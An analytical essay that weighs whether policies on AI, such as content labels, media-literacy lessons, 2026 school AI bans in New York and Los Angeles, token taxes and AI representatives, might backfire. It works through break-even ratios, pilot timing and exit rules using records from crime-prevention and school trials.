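Labels on AI-generated content are cheap and popular. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them in two randomized experiments, published in 2024, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling headlines as false. Many readers apparently assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help.

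Other labels seem to have no effect. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and her colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. This null result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will protect voters from persuasive AI.

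Media-literacy lessons have a better record but a similar side effect. In 2020, Andrew Guess and his colleagues tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in an American sample and 17.5% among well-educated Indians, but had no clear effect in a rural part of India. In 2024, Emma Hoes and her colleagues tested media-literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people more skeptical of false claims but also lowered their trust in true ones.

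Whether that counts as a backfire depends partly on what people normally read. Suppose someone believes every story she sees, and 95 of every 100 are true. If a lesson leads her to reject one in ten of the false stories and one in 100 of the true ones, she avoids half a mistake per 100 stories but makes almost one new one. She is better at spotting false news but makes slightly more mistakes overall. Experiments that show people equal numbers of true and false headlines would not detect this increase.

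### School bans, AI taxes and AI representatives

New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted AI in September 2026. New York's one-year ban on student use of generative AI through eighth grade affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of its enrollment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students while it develops a policy.

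The bans could easily have no effect. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, points out that students can still use ChatGPT at home on their own devices. The bans could also backfire if students who never practice using AI under a teacher's supervision come to rely on it more carelessly later. Nobody has results yet, and Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, says in the Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) that a year is "not nearly enough time" to evaluate the question.

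Income support has been tested in many more trials. The American trials of guaranteed income mostly found modest benefits or none. Because they tested payments to people when employers still needed their work, they are a poor guide to what would happen if hardly anyone could earn a living.

Governments would also have to find the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The paper compares a future state funded by AI to countries funded by oil, which have little reason to look after their citizens. This comparison is too sweeping, since it wrongly describes most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Those two countries illustrate a different danger, because their governments have spent oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in how they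 are ruled. A token tax could backfire by doing the same. It might keep people comfortable while making the government depend on AI companies instead of taxpayers, which is one of the ways Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence.

*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* favors giving everyone an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. It also proposes requiring AI companies to let others customize their models, so that many firms could compete to offer trustworthy representatives. A commenter objects that until AI is very capable, companies and governments will use it more skillfully than ordinary people, and that once it is, ordinary people will have no bargaining power left. Another replies that the powerful are not a single group and will often check one another. Nobody has run a trial that could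 settle this, although a city could test such advisers now on a modest task, such as helping tenants in disputes with landlords.

### How much harm would outweigh the good?

Suppose a share *b* of policies help, with an average benefit *B*, and a share *h* do harm, with an average harm *H*. The rest do nothing. If we ignore costs, acting is better than not acting when *bB* is greater than *hH*. Acting and not acting are equally good when *H*/*B* = *b*/*h*.

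The crime prevention count had 232 helpful results and 22 harmful ones, so the break-even point is 232/22, or about 10.5. The table shows the break-even point for other records.

| Record | Helpful to harmful | Break-even: average harm as a multiple of average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention programs | 232 to 22 | 10.5 |
| School trials | 32 to 4 | 8.0 |
| Health effects of US social policies | 49% to 7% | 7.0 |
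| Earlier example with much hidden harm | 69% to 31% | 2.2 |
| The four worst types of crime program | 6 to 10 | 0.6 |

The fourth row is less alarming than it looks, because harmful programs in that example do 0.06 SD of harm on average, while helpful ones do 0.10 SD of good. The ratio of average harm to average benefit is about 0.6, far below the break-even ratio of 2.2.

The last row shows when the risk of backfire should stop a policy. If a proposal is more like Scared Straight or a boot camp than the average program, it is not worth trying, even if the harm from a backfire would be somewhat smaller than the benefit from success.

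Benefits and harms here are both measured relative to doing nothing, so they already include the damage from inaction. If people would otherwise lose a great deal of influence, a policy that prevents the loss has a large benefit, and adding a separate penalty for inaction would count that loss twice.

Whether a harmful policy can be undone can matter more than the ratio. Suppose a policy that works brings benefits for ten years, but officials notice a harmful one and stop it after two. Using the crime prevention ratio, acting would be a mistake only if the harm per year were at least about 53 times the benefit per year. If nobody could undo the harm and it lasted 50 years, the threshold would fall to about 2.1 times.

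Costs matter too, because most policies in such a record achieve nothing. On the crime prevention record, the break-even point drops from 10.5 to 7.6 if the average cost is a tenth of the average benefit, and to 1.8 if it is three-tenths. When harms are about as large as benefits, wasted money is a bigger reason to hesitate than backfire.

### When a pilot is worth the wait

Officials can also try a policy on a small scale first. Suppose a policy would last 20 years and nobody could stop it once it was in force. Running a two-year pilot first would give up a tenth of the benefits but, if the pilot's results are always correct, prevent all of the harm. The table uses the crime prevention ratio, ignores costs, and shows how large the average harm has to be before waiting is better than acting at once.

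| Type of pilot | Waiting is better if the average harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Two years, never wrong | 1.1 times the average benefit |
| Five years, never wrong | 2.6 times |
| Two years, rejects one in five helpful policies | 3.0 times |
| Two years, with a 25% chance that it is then too late to adopt the policy | 3.4 times |
| Two years, with a 50% chance that it is then too late | 5.8 times |

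It is therefore worth waiting for a quick, reliable pilot before adopting an irreversible policy, even if the policy's potential harms are only slightly larger than its potential benefits. The case for waiting weakens quickly if the pilot is unreliable or the opportunity to adopt the policy may disappear. A pilot the size of a typical school trial would fail to detect the benefits of most modestly helpful policies, so officials who adopted only policies with statistically significant results would reject many good ones.

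The chance of acting too late is the hardest number to estimate. According to the token tax proposal, governments must pass such a tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that researchers think the time to prepare is now. Neither source gives a probability, and advocates of almost any policy will call it urgent.

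The case for pilots is stronger when running costs are counted, because pilots save the money a government would have spent on policies that don't work. If harms are as large as benefits and a policy's running cost is a tenth of its average benefit, it would be worth waiting about six years for a pilot that is never wrong, compared with just under two years if costs are ignored.

If officials can stop a policy, a better option is to start now, monitor the results and end the policy if it does harm. If they learn as much in two years this way as they would from a pilot, they also gain two years of benefits from the policies that work. Using the crime prevention ratio, this approach is better than a pilot unless the average harm is more than 10.5 times the average benefit.

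### How much caution do these policies deserve?

One reason to be more cautious than these figures suggest is that they come from the wrong kind of policy. Nobody knows how often laws backfire, and trials of small programs miss much of the feedback that a national policy sets off. The average harm can also depend on a few extreme cases. If 99 of every 100 harmful policies did as much harm as the average helpful policy does good, but the remaining one did 1,000 times as much harm, the average harm would be 11 times the average benefit. A count of a few dozen backfires could easily miss a case like that.

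Some of the proposed remedies could plausibly be that bad. A government strong enough to control every use of AI would be hard for its citizens to resist, whoever ran it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand decisions to AI could also be a "grave mistake" if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but finds all the known remedies horrible. He argues that countries would find it harder to coordinate limits on AI use than a pause in AI development.

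But acting could also have extreme benefits. If one helpful policy in 1,000 prevented a permanent loss of human influence, it could matter more than all the rest. People who hold back only because acting might cause an unlikely disaster are being selectively cautious if they ignore the unlikely disasters that might result from not acting.

The evidence also suggests that measures are more likely to have no effect than to backfire. Students can get around a school ban, overseers may approve whatever they see, and labels didn't make AI-written arguments less persuasive. An ineffective measure can still do harm if it convinces people that they have dealt with the problem, but the remedy is to check whether it works and try something stronger if it doesn't.

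The argument for acting is strongest for policies that governments can undo, such as labels, reporting requirements and temporary limits on AI use. A general fear of backfire is a weak reason to delay these policies, but a much better reason to delay a permanent transfer of power to a new agency, or a tax that would make the state dependent on AI companies, because the people harmed might no longer be able to reverse the decision.

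### Monitoring and exit rules

People use the word "caution" both for watching a policy closely and for not adopting it. A government can limit a backfire by monitoring the policy. If it does nothing instead, it avoids causing a backfire but gives up every benefit and learns nothing about what works.

An exit rule needs more than an expiry date. It must specify in advance what officials will measure, how bad a result would end the policy, and who decides. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York and Los Angeles both banned ChatGPT around the start of 2023 and were reconsidering within months. School systems can therefore reverse such bans quickly, but the two districts gained little evidence from theirs. Reversal may be harder this time because the campaigners are better organized and would oppose it.

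The new bans expire after a year, but press reports of them mention no comparison group. The districts could still create one. New York plans to let some high school students use AI under supervision, and it could choose the schools by lottery. If either district decides to lift its ban, it could lift it first in a randomly chosen half of its schools and test all students on work they do without AI. To learn whether students had become more dependent on AI, it would also need to ask how often they use it at home and whether they check its answers.
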